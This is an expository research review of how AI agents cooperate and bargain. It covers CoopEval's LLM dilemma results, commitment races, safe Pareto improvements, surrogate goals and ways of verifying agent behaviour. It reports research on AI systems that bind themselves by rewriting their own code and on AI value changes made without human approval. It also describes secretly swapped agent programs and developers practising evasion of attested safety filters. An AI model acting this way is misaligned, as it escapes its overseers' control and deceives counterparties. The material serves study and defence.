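Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to find out whether language models use such devices when they are available. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four dilemmas:

| Game | Choice | All cooperate | All defect | Best payoff for a lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
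| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate or defect | 2 each | 1 each | 3 |
| Public goods, three players | contribute 1 unit, which becomes 1.5 and is shared equally, or keep it | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | set a price from 2 to 5; the cheaper seller gains 2 and the other loses 2, relative to the lower price | 5 each | 2 each | 6 |
| Trust | player 1 invests or not; player 2 shares the returns or not | 10 each | 4 each | 20, for player 2 |

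Without any commitment device, Qwen and the non-reasoning Gemini defected almost every time, just like the newer reasoning models. This contrasts with earlier studies, which had linked defection in single rounds to training for reasoning.

The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism: repetition, reputation and the two outside devices, mediators and contracts. They group them together because all four change the situation without changing what the agents want.

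- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see their partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** every agent proposes a mediator, the agents vote for all the proposals they approve of, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
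- **Contracts:** the agents propose and vote on payments in the same way, and the winning contract takes effect if every player accepts it.

Voting avoids the problem of agents choosing different but equally good mediators.

### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another combination of moves that every player prefers to it, each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces the preferred payoffs. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning the strategies remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, so no player relies on a threat they would not want to carry out.

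Each time, the proof has the players make the preferred moves and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. A mediator makes the preferred moves if everyone delegates. If anyone doesn't, it makes the old equilibrium moves for those who do. Under a contract, anyone who makes the preferred move receives a large payment from each of the other players, so the payments cancel when everyone complies.

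The theorem covers fewer outcomes than the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues for commitment devices, because it starts from an equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. It also does not rule out failure, since it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect, ignore the mediator and reject the contract.

### How well the mechanisms worked

The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives average points in the prisoner's dilemma alone, before selection.

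| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.77 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated | 1.41 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | not calculated | 1.36 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.84 |

The models could design useful devices themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Mediation scored lower than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one option was always best but still randomised to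 "stay unpredictable".

Contracts produced high total payoffs but did not divide them fairly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but it shows that a model can accept payments that leave it worse off. Weaker models may also find contracts harder to understand. In a stag hunt added for comparison, contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

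Changing partners greatly reduced cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs fell from 1.77 with a fixed partner to 1.41 with changing ones. Fuller records lowered the average score further. In theory they should help, because a player who defected may have been punishing someone else's defection, which only that other player's record can show. The models often wrote that they were unsure of their partners' intentions, and they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Shorter records and a lower chance of further rounds both improved cooperation, although the latter should weaken the incentive to protect a reputation.

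### Selection for higher payoffs

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative GPT-4o and the average score fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average score rose almost to the level of full cooperation.

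Selection favors models that earn more against the current population, so early success did not always last. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest as the mix of models changed. The simulation only chose among six existing models, so it does not show whether cooperation would survive a new agent trained to exploit the contracts or mediators.

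In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Cooperative AI Foundation, September 2026), Tewolde cautions that the ranking compares particular versions of each mechanism. Reputation might have done better if the agents could have agreed on a norm for judging past behaviour. He suggests that contracts and mediators did well because agents can easily see what these devices change. He is now testing whether they expose weak agents to exploitation or help agents collude against outsiders. He also proposes "mechanism cards" that would list what a device requires, what it guarantees and how it has failed.

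The first follow-up, by Kundu and colleagues, added similarity scores to the comparison. When the scores came from personality or moral questions, agents recovered about 72 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma, less than the 83 percent for mediation and 77 percent for repetition in the original study. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity just above mediation, but they compare their prisoner's dilemma figure with mediation's average across all four dilemmas, 69.5 percent. The two studies also used different models, so any close ranking is uncertain.

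### Why planning agents cooperated where CoopEval's models defected

CoopEval's single-round results seem to conflict with the August 2026 finding by Meulemans and colleagues that foundation model agents settle on cooperation when they plan optimally. A simple model from Kundu and colleagues can account for both. In this model, an agent that considers changing its strategy expects its partner to make the same change with probability b, and otherwise to keep its current strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives the same threshold as the embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection is stable when b is at most one half, and mutual cooperation when b is at least one half. At b = 0, the model reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues offer the model as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether a rational agent should reason this way.

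In CoopEval's single-round test, the models had no record of their partner's behaviour and no information about how similar the partner was to them, so they had little reason to assume a high b. The result supports the claim that current models defect against strangers when nothing links their choices.

Meulemans and colleagues' agents differed in two ways. When planning, they could treat a possible move as evidence about what their partner would do. According to Kundu and colleagues, they could also infer that their partner was similar to them from the interaction histories available when they made their final decision. The result supports the claim that agents can cooperate when they have evidence of similarity and treat their own choice as evidence of their partner's. It does not show that they would cooperate with a partner they knew nothing about.

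Kundu and colleagues' experiment suggests that information about the partner matters a lot. With prompts based on CoopEval's, a high enough similarity score made six of the nine models cooperate fully, without any special planning method. Testing the same models with and without planning, and with and without a history, would separate the effects of planning and history.

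## Disagreement over which cooperative outcome to choose

Programs, mediators and contracts can make mutual cooperation stable, but they can also make many other agreements stable, including lopsided ones. Agents that can bind themselves therefore face the new problem of settling how much each of them gets.

This happens even in the prisoner's dilemma, where programs written for different splits defect against each other and leave both players with a payoff of 1. Each player would like to be the only one that holds out for more than an equal share.

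A simpler game has the same structure and a more costly clash. Each agent either insists on its favourite agreement or yields:

| | Column insists | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Row yields** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a version of chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields, and a third in which both randomise. If Column insists with probability p, Row gets 3(1 − p) on average by insisting and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p by yielding. These are equal when p is one half, so in the third equilibrium each agent insists half the time. The agents then clash in a quarter of their encounters and average 1.5 each.

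Row and Column could agree beforehand that both will yield, which gives each 2. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that agents can only judge such a deal against what they would get without it. If Row expects Column to yield, Row expects 3 and will turn down 2. Column may be just as confident that Row will yield. Even an agent that expects a clash has a reason to claim that it expects 3, because the claim might get it better terms.

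### How programs clash

Agents that can read each other's code still face this problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time and each principal prefers a different slot. The same reasoning applies here. Suppose Row thinks Column may submit a program that yields if Row's program is exactly the text "always insist" and insists otherwise. Against this program, "always insist" gets Row 3, and any other program gets at most 1.

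Let s be the probability Row assigns to Column submitting this program, and suppose Column otherwise submits "always insist". Row then expects a payoff of 3s from "always insist" and 1 from "always yield", so it submits "always insist" if s is above one third. If Column has similar beliefs about Row, both submit "always insist" and get 0.

Each program was the best choice given what its owner believed. Game theorists call this a *subjective equilibrium*. It is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because the beliefs can be wrong, and in this case both owners were wrong.

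### The race to commit

The agents above commit at the same time. If one agent can commit first, it may take most of the gains, as with smart contracts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Once such an agent learns that the other has irrevocably committed to insisting, it yields, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0.

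Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. An agent that learns of the other's commitment will give in to it, so it may do better to commit before finding out. It may even do better not to think too carefully about the other agent, since careful thought could reveal the commitment just as a message could.

Suppose Row must decide now whether to commit, and Column has already committed with probability c. If Column has not committed, it will adapt to whatever Row does. Row's expected payoffs are:

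- from committing now, 3(1 − c);
- from waiting, c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c, because Row yields to a committed Column and shares equally with an uncommitted one.

Committing is better if c is below one half. The payoffs are the same as those for insisting and yielding in the original game. The race has moved the game to an earlier stage, when both agents know less.

This can end badly even if neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing unreasonable demands but have different standards of what is reasonable. Suppose they must divide 12 hours of computing time, and the second can use at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent 6 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives 8 hours and the second 4. If the first agent commits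 to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and the second to the Nash split, they demand 14 hours in total, and each considers the other's demand unreasonable.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have learned enough to foresee it. Each gains by committing early, even though they would all be better off waiting. Another objection is that people rarely carry out costly threats. He answers that people cannot bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. He presents the whole argument as strong claims that he holds tentatively.

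### What would weaken the incentive

Committing early helps only if the other agent learns of the commitment in time to adapt. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent agent could avoid being pressured in this way by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends the narrower claim that the proposed solution can stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Delaying the simulation also does nothing to stop two agents from blindly committing to incompatible demands.

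Retaliation could make early commitment less attractive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, mention the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split. In the insisting game, if Column insists with probability r against an agent committed to insisting, the commitment earns 3(1 − r) on average. When r is above one third, this is less than the 2 from sharing equally.

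But retaliating lowers Column's payoff by 1 each time, so Column will do it only if it has made a commitment of its own, has a reputation to protect or has a vengeful temperament. The policy also deters only agents that know about it. If Row committed earlier, believing that Column would give in, Column's policy leads to a clash.

Agents could also make commitments they withdraw if their demands turn out to be incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, discusses this in an April 2026 research agenda. Its example is two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if it discovers the conflict. But an agent known to back down invites higher demands, so each may prefer a commitment it cannot withdraw.

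### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot rule out a clash may still be able to make it less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer study principals who have delegates play a game for them. The principals trust their delegates to play well but cannot predict what they will do. By default, the principals tell the delegates to play the original game, Γ. Let Π(Γ) be the resulting outcome, and let uᵢ be principal i's payoff. The principals could instead agree on a modified game, Γˢ, by restricting the delegates' moves or giving them different payoffs to pursue.

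Γˢ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if, for every principal i,

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

It is a *strict* one if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better. The formula always uses the principals' real payoffs, whatever the delegates pursue. "With certainty" means that no principal ends up worse off, however the original game would have gone, so the principals need not estimate how likely each outcome is.

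To compare two games without predicting either, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates:

- They never make strictly dominated moves, and deleting such moves from a game does not change how they play the rest.
- If two games without dominated moves are the same apart from the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs, the delegates play them in corresponding ways.

Their main example involves two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. A country could also stay unarmed, but an armed neighbour would then invade, so by default both raise armies. The two parliaments agree to tell their delegates to leave the armies at home, and to treat two rival unarmed claims as if they gave each country −3. The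 delegates face the same choices and payoffs as before, so wherever there would have been a war, there are now two unarmed claims, which are really worth 1 to each country.

The insisting game can be modified in the same way. Suppose the principals agree to replace the clash with a milder one worth 0.5 to each, for example by using a lottery that leads to a full clash three times out of four and to both yielding otherwise. They still instruct their delegates to treat a clash as worth 0.

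| Delegates' choices | Share of encounters | Real payoffs before | Real payoffs after | Payoffs the delegates pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 25% | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Only Row insists | 25% | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only Column insists | 25% | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Both yield | 25% | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Each principal's average rises from 1.5 to 1.625, a gain of 0.125. If clashes happen with some other probability q, the gain is 0.5q, which is never negative. A principal who is sure the other side will yield expects neither to gain nor to lose by agreeing. Neither side's bargaining position changes, because the delegates insist exactly as often as before.

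The agreement would backfire if the delegates pursued the new payoffs. Against an agent that insists with probability p, insisting would then earn 0.5p + 3(1 − p) and yielding would earn 2 − p. These are equal when p is two thirds. If both delegates insisted at that rate, they would clash in four encounters out of nine and average 1.33, less than the 1.5 they got when a clash was worth nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can produce any safe Pareto improvement if the default gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Here each player could submit a program that tells its delegate to play the modified game if the other program is identical, and to insist if it is not. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1. This equilibrium is as fragile as CliqueBot's because it requires the programs' texts to match.

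### When delegates respond to the real payoffs

It may be impossible to tell delegates to pursue artificial payoffs, or the other side may be unable to check that this has happened. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards. In its *token games*, players commit to what they will really do for each combination of symbols, such as "insist" and "yield", and then choose between the symbols. The real consequences must preserve the bargaining structure, which means that each player's new payoffs must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

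This rules out an improvement in the insisting game. Neither player's payoff at (3, 1) or (1, 3) can rise without lowering the other's, so Row's payoffs of 3 and 1 must both stay the same. A rule of the required form that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so the clash stays at 0. Side payments do not help either, because every outcome except the clash already gives the players the largest possible total, 4.

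An outsider can provide what is missing. In the scheme that Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose, the players sell an outsider a security whose value depends on the result of the token game. Applied to the insisting game, it could work as follows:

1. The players offer a security that pays 4 if both choose "insist" and nothing otherwise. A buyer who puts the probability of this at one quarter would pay up to 1 for it, and the players share the 1 equally.
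2. If both choose "insist", they really both yield. This gives them 2 each, which they hand over to the buyer.
3. Otherwise, they do what their symbols say and owe the buyer nothing.

Every payoff in the table is now 0.5 higher, so the players' incentives to insist or yield are unchanged, and each averages 2 instead of 1.5. The players need not agree on how likely a clash is, since any price above zero leaves both better off. But the payoffs have to be transferable, like money, and the buyer has to trust that the players have not secretly arranged to avoid the clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such schemes exist for essentially every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. In their experiments on randomly generated games, adding payments between players made safe Pareto improvements more common and larger than earlier methods did.

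The designer of a marketplace for agents could use the same kind of comparison. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who decides which game two people will play. Whether the game of chicken is better for them than receiving a fixed $5 each depends on how they would play it. But some games are better than others no matter how the players choose among equilibria, and a designer can identify these games without predicting that choice.

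### Surrogate goals

The idea of surrogate goals began as a response to threats. An agent that expects threats gives its successor an extra goal that the original agent does not care about. The aim is for anyone seeking a concession to threaten this surrogate goal instead of something the original agent values. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

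For this to work, the successor must give in to threats against the surrogate as readily as it would to threats against its original goal. If it gave in less readily, the threatener would go back to threatening the original goal, and if it gave in more readily, the threatener could extract more from it. Suppose the successor gives in to either threat 60 percent of the time, and that carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 if it harms the original goal but only by 0.5 if it harms the surrogate. Threatening the surrogate instead of the original goal then raises the threatener's expected payoff by 0.2, and the original agent loses nothing it cares about when the threat is carried out.

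The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda argues that an agent should probably adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If it decides how stubborn to be first, it may set its demands too high, because later threats would target the surrogate goal, which it does not yet care about. The agenda also warns that developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval even when it cannot reach any humans.

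### Programs that renegotiate

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off once everyone has adopted it. Each player still has to want to adopt it before knowing what the others will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this question in program games, for players who have probabilistic beliefs about each other's programs. They start with a *renegotiation program*, which wraps around any default program:

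```
1  read the other program
2  if it is also a renegotiation program:
3      work out how the two default programs would play each other
4      if both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome:
5          play this program's part of the improvement
6      otherwise:
7          make the move the default program would have made
8  otherwise:
9      run the default program against the other program
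```

Suppose Row and Column both always insist by default. These defaults would clash and give each player 0, but if both programs propose the milder clash, each player gets 0.5. If the proposals differ, or only one program renegotiates, the programs play their defaults.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well with some renegotiation program as with its original program, if the player is certain that the other side will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This means that, unless the two programs agree on an improvement, the other program must treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default program inside it. Making the original program the default inside a renegotiation program then changes nothing when there is no agreement and can only help when there is one. Because renegotiation may make no difference, they add the assumption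 that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

### Agreeing on an improvement

The players still have to choose an improvement. Row would most like to replace the clash with (3, 1), and Column with (1, 3). If each proposes its favourite, the proposals differ and the players clash after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both programs. If the sets do not overlap, the programs play their defaults.

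The players can then guarantee themselves a floor, which the paper calls the *Pareto meet minimum*. This is the lowest payoff that each player gets in any efficient outcome, where an efficient outcome is one that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the insisting game, the floor is 1 for each player, which is what a player gets by yielding to an insister. It works as follows when both defaults insist:

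- Row adds every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row at least 1, from (1, 1) up to (3, 1).
- Column adds every outcome that gives Row exactly 1 and Column at least 1, from (1, 1) up to (1, 3).
- If they accept nothing else, the sets overlap only at (1, 1), so each gets 1 instead of 0.

Row can offer these outcomes without rewarding Column for insisting, because none of them gives Column more than it would get by giving in completely. A more generous offer, such as (2, 2), could backfire by giving Column a reason to hold out for (2, 2) when it might otherwise have accepted (3, 1).

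Each program's set must also depend on the other program. Suppose Column's program would have accepted an outcome worth 2 to Row and 0.8 to Column. If Row had added (1, 1) to its set regardless, the shared rule might pick (1, 1) instead, and Row would get 1 rather than 2. A program that reads the other's set first can leave (1, 1) out in this case.

The guarantee also requires each player to be certain that, if it adds outcomes of this kind, the other player will not remove outcomes that the first player would have liked better. The players must be able to randomise together as well, since they reach (1, 1) by randomising between a clash and both yielding.

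DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can get the same results under any rule for picking from the overlap, by changing the sets they announce. Players must still use the same rule, but neither has a reason to prefer a particular one, so choosing it does not recreate the bargaining problem.

This is only a partial solution, because DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the floor cannot be raised in general. Two players with unlucky beliefs may get 1 each even though 2 each was available. The economist Matthew Rabin had found the same floor in 1991 for players who talk before a game, but he assumed that they know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues make the weaker assumption that each player's program is a best reply to that player's beliefs.

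### When a softer clash leads to higher demands

Just as people with insurance may take more risks, agents that expect a clash to do them little harm may demand more. If Row knows that the floor makes a clash worth 1, insisting earns 3 or 1 and yielding earns 2 or 1, so Row loses nothing by insisting. If both agents reason this way, they always clash and get 1 each, which is less than the 1.5 they averaged before they had any protection.

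An agent should therefore offer a milder clash only to agents that do not raise their demands in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two ways to make this precise:

- *Participation independence*: the agent demands the same as it would if the other side had not joined the agreement.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

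An agent might demand 60 percent whether or not the other side joins, but only because it expects the other side to join. If it had known that the other side would refuse, it would have demanded 50 percent. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers have not settled which of the two an agent should require.

The agenda also lists weak points in the 2024 results. The program that guarantees the floor needs reworking because it makes its offer too freely, which encourages the other side to bargain harder. The proofs assume that the agents commit independently of each other, which a commitment race prevents, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption. The agents must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation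 may be false if agents base their demands on crude signs, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

Oesterheld has identified a different gap, which is that an agreement that improves on the default may not be the best plan available to each player. For example, Row might prefer committing to insist over playing the modified game.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not confident that they will. In April 2026, its informal impression was that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about the idea. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

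### Private information

Agents that can commit may still clash if they do not know how strong the other is. Suppose one agent in ten is strong, and each knows only its own strength. When a strong agent clashes with a weak one, the strong agent gets 2.5 and the weak one gets 0. Two strong agents get 0.5 each, and two weak ones get 0 each. The other payoffs in the insisting game stay the same. Every clash gives the two agents less than 4 in total, so they could always do better together by avoiding it.

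No commitment device can guarantee this while strength remains private. A strong agent can secure 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.3 on average by insisting, so it will not accept less. A weak agent can pretend to be strong, and if the agents never clash, nobody finds out. An agreement without clashes must therefore give weak agents the same average payoff as strong ones. Each player would then need at least 2.3, or 4.6 in total, but only 4 is available.

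Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, describes exactly what conditional commitments can achieve when players have private information. The payoffs must meet three conditions:

- They are feasible.
- They are *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player gains by misrepresenting what it knows.
- They are *interim individually rational*, meaning that each player, given what it knows about itself, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down.

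When everyone knows everything, the second condition no longer applies and the theorem resembles that of Kalai and colleagues. In the example, no agreement that avoids clashes meets all three conditions. The same conflict arises in trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, there is generally no way to ensure, without outside money, that every worthwhile sale goes through.

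In the example, the conflict disappears if agents can prove their strength. They could then agree that when a strong agent meets a weak one, the strong agent gets 2.6 and the weak one 1.4, and that two agents of equal strength get 2 each. Strong agents would average 2.54 and weak ones 1.94, both more than they could secure alone. Strong agents would choose to reveal their strength, so others could infer that any agent that didn't was weak.

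Agents sometimes need to be able to attach conditions to disclosing information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, gives examples in which players reach a fully efficient outcome if they can disclose information on condition that the other side has made suitable commitments, but not if they can only disclose it unconditionally.

Suppose a strong agent can prove its strength only by revealing a flaw that would let the other agent win a clash. If it reveals the flaw to everyone, it loses its advantage, and if it stays silent, others treat it as weak. But it could submit a program that reveals the proof only to a program bound to honour the 2.6 to 1.4 split, so that the other agent learns about the flaw only when it can no longer exploit that flaw.

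DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach works only if agents can prove the information they disclose. If a weak agent could produce the same evidence, disclosing it would change nothing. The results on renegotiation assume that both players know all the payoffs, so they do not yet cover private information. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that conditional disclosure could extend them to do so.

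## Whether an AI system can show another what it will do

In a program game, a computer gives each program the source code of the others and then runs exactly that code. Agents that meet in a marketplace have no computer to do this, so each receives only a file and a claim that the file will choose the other agent's move. Program equilibrium helps them only if the claim is true and they can work out what the file does.

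An imperfect check can still deter cheating. Suppose Row shows Column a program that cooperates with cooperators but secretly runs one that defects. Column detects the swap with probability d before moving, and then defects too. Row averages 3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d from cheating and 2 from honesty, so Row does better by cheating only if d is below one half. The check must be more reliable when there is more to gain from cheating. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 3, Column would have to detect at least eight in nine swaps.

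### What determines an agent's behaviour

The behaviour of a deployed agent depends on:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the precision with which the computer stores them;
- the prompt, including any instructions that the other side cannot see;
- the tools the agent can use and the results they return;
- the surrounding software, which selects what the model reads, picks words at random from its predictions and carries out its decisions;
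- the principal, who may change any of these after the other agent has checked them.

Even a customer who pays for a named model can't see most of this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as running a smaller model, cutting the text the model reads or reusing an old answer. A principal who wants to defect could do so with an even smaller change, perhaps one extra line in the prompt.

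### Publishing the code or weights

Publishing an agent lets the other side study it and run copies of it. This takes almost no computation, but it gives away a trade secret, and the other side could use its copy to find the lowest price the agent will accept. Publication also doesn't prove that the principal runs the published model.

Even with the true weights, a copy may behave differently from the original. To match, it needs the same prompt, tool results and random numbers, and rounding can still make the outputs differ. On a computer that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Language models do billions of such additions. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the results vary with the software, the order of the additions and the number of requests processed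 together, and that one changed word changes every later word.

This breaks the simulation methods that rely on shared random numbers, because every copy has to reproduce the same history, but a player can still estimate how often an agent cooperates.

### Attestation by hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a region of a computer that the hardware seals off from everything else, including the machine's owner. When software loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces to the manufacturer. Column can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the code Row published. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a match is evidence that a genuine device launched the approved software.

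Confidential computing and attestation now add little delay when the system is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that such a system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed when answering requests, although standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent. They work at Confidential.ai and did not test security. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting a processor and a GPU together took about 1.2 seconds.

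Column still has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that recent designs have kept overhead low by sacrificing resistance to physical attacks. That is a serious weakness if Row's principal owns the machine, because Column then wants to check the same person who has physical access to it.

The fingerprint also covers only what loads at launch. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use this to attest a public safety filter and then load a private agent inside it, so users can verify the filter without seeing the agent. Responses took 25 to 38 percent longer, each attestation added about a tenth of a second, and the server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. The check caught every change the researchers made to the filter, the response or the signed document.

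But an attested filter can still work poorly. Jin and colleagues tested one that caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting past it.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's output

A provider can also prove, without special hardware, which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. After the model answers, the provider's computer expresses the calculation as equations and builds a proof that the committed weights satisfy them for that prompt and answer. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

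The random numbers must come from outside the provider's control. Otherwise the provider could rerun the model until it happened to defect and then produce a proof of that run. Solberg's system, Sable, derives them partly from a number the customer supplies.

Generating proofs has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds (about 0.02 seconds per token), at a total cost of 6.4 cents. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems.

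| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters |
| Tokens covered per second, one GPU | 44 | about 111 |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 41–50 times | 71–93 times (reading the prompt only) |
| Size of proof | 141 MB | about 19 MB |
| Keeps the weights secret | no | yes |
| What it checks | the whole reply, including random choices | one token by default |

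The figures come from Solberg and Song, and the two systems ran on different GPUs. Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding problem but changes the model. In Sable's version, the most likely next token differs from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions in a standard text, though the version scores only 1.4 points lower on a broad knowledge test. The proofs apply only if a provider serves the whole-number version.

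Some schemes need less computation because they check only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to a record of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. Song's scheme works with the model as the provider runs it, but at its default settings it tolerates a provider that replaces just under half the tokens. Song designed it to catch providers that save money, and it does not cover small changes that a provider makes to the output after running the full calculation. This exclusion matters here because cooperating and defecting may differ by a single token.

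Even a complete proof of inference covers only one answer that the model has already given. It does not establish what the model will do next, whether its tools returned accurate information or whether the principal will act on the answer. Because the proof is available only after the decision, two agents that each wait for the other's proof before deciding will never decide. FairBots avoid this deadlock because they prove facts about code before running it. Agents that use proofs of inference would need another solution, such as submitting both decisions to a third party that carries them out only after checking the proofs.

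### Audits and repeated tests

An auditor can examine what agents will not show each other, including the prompt, the tools and the rules for changing them. The audit is evidence about the system as it was on the day of the audit. The main difficulty may be the disclosure an audit requires, rather than the computing. Jin and colleagues point out that developers treat their prompts as trade secrets, and that agents on different platforms may have no auditor they both trust. They also mention *attestable audits*, which use trusted hardware to show that the model a user is talking to is one that passed the audit. Without something like this, every change of model or prompt calls for a new audit.

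Column can test an agent without access to its workings. If the agent cooperates in 300 independent tests, Column can be about 95 percent confident that it defects less than 1 percent of the time, since an agent that defected more often would pass all 300 with a probability below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. But this calculation assumes that the real encounter is drawn from the same situations as the tests, and a principal can exploit any difference between them with a deviation that the tests cannot detect.

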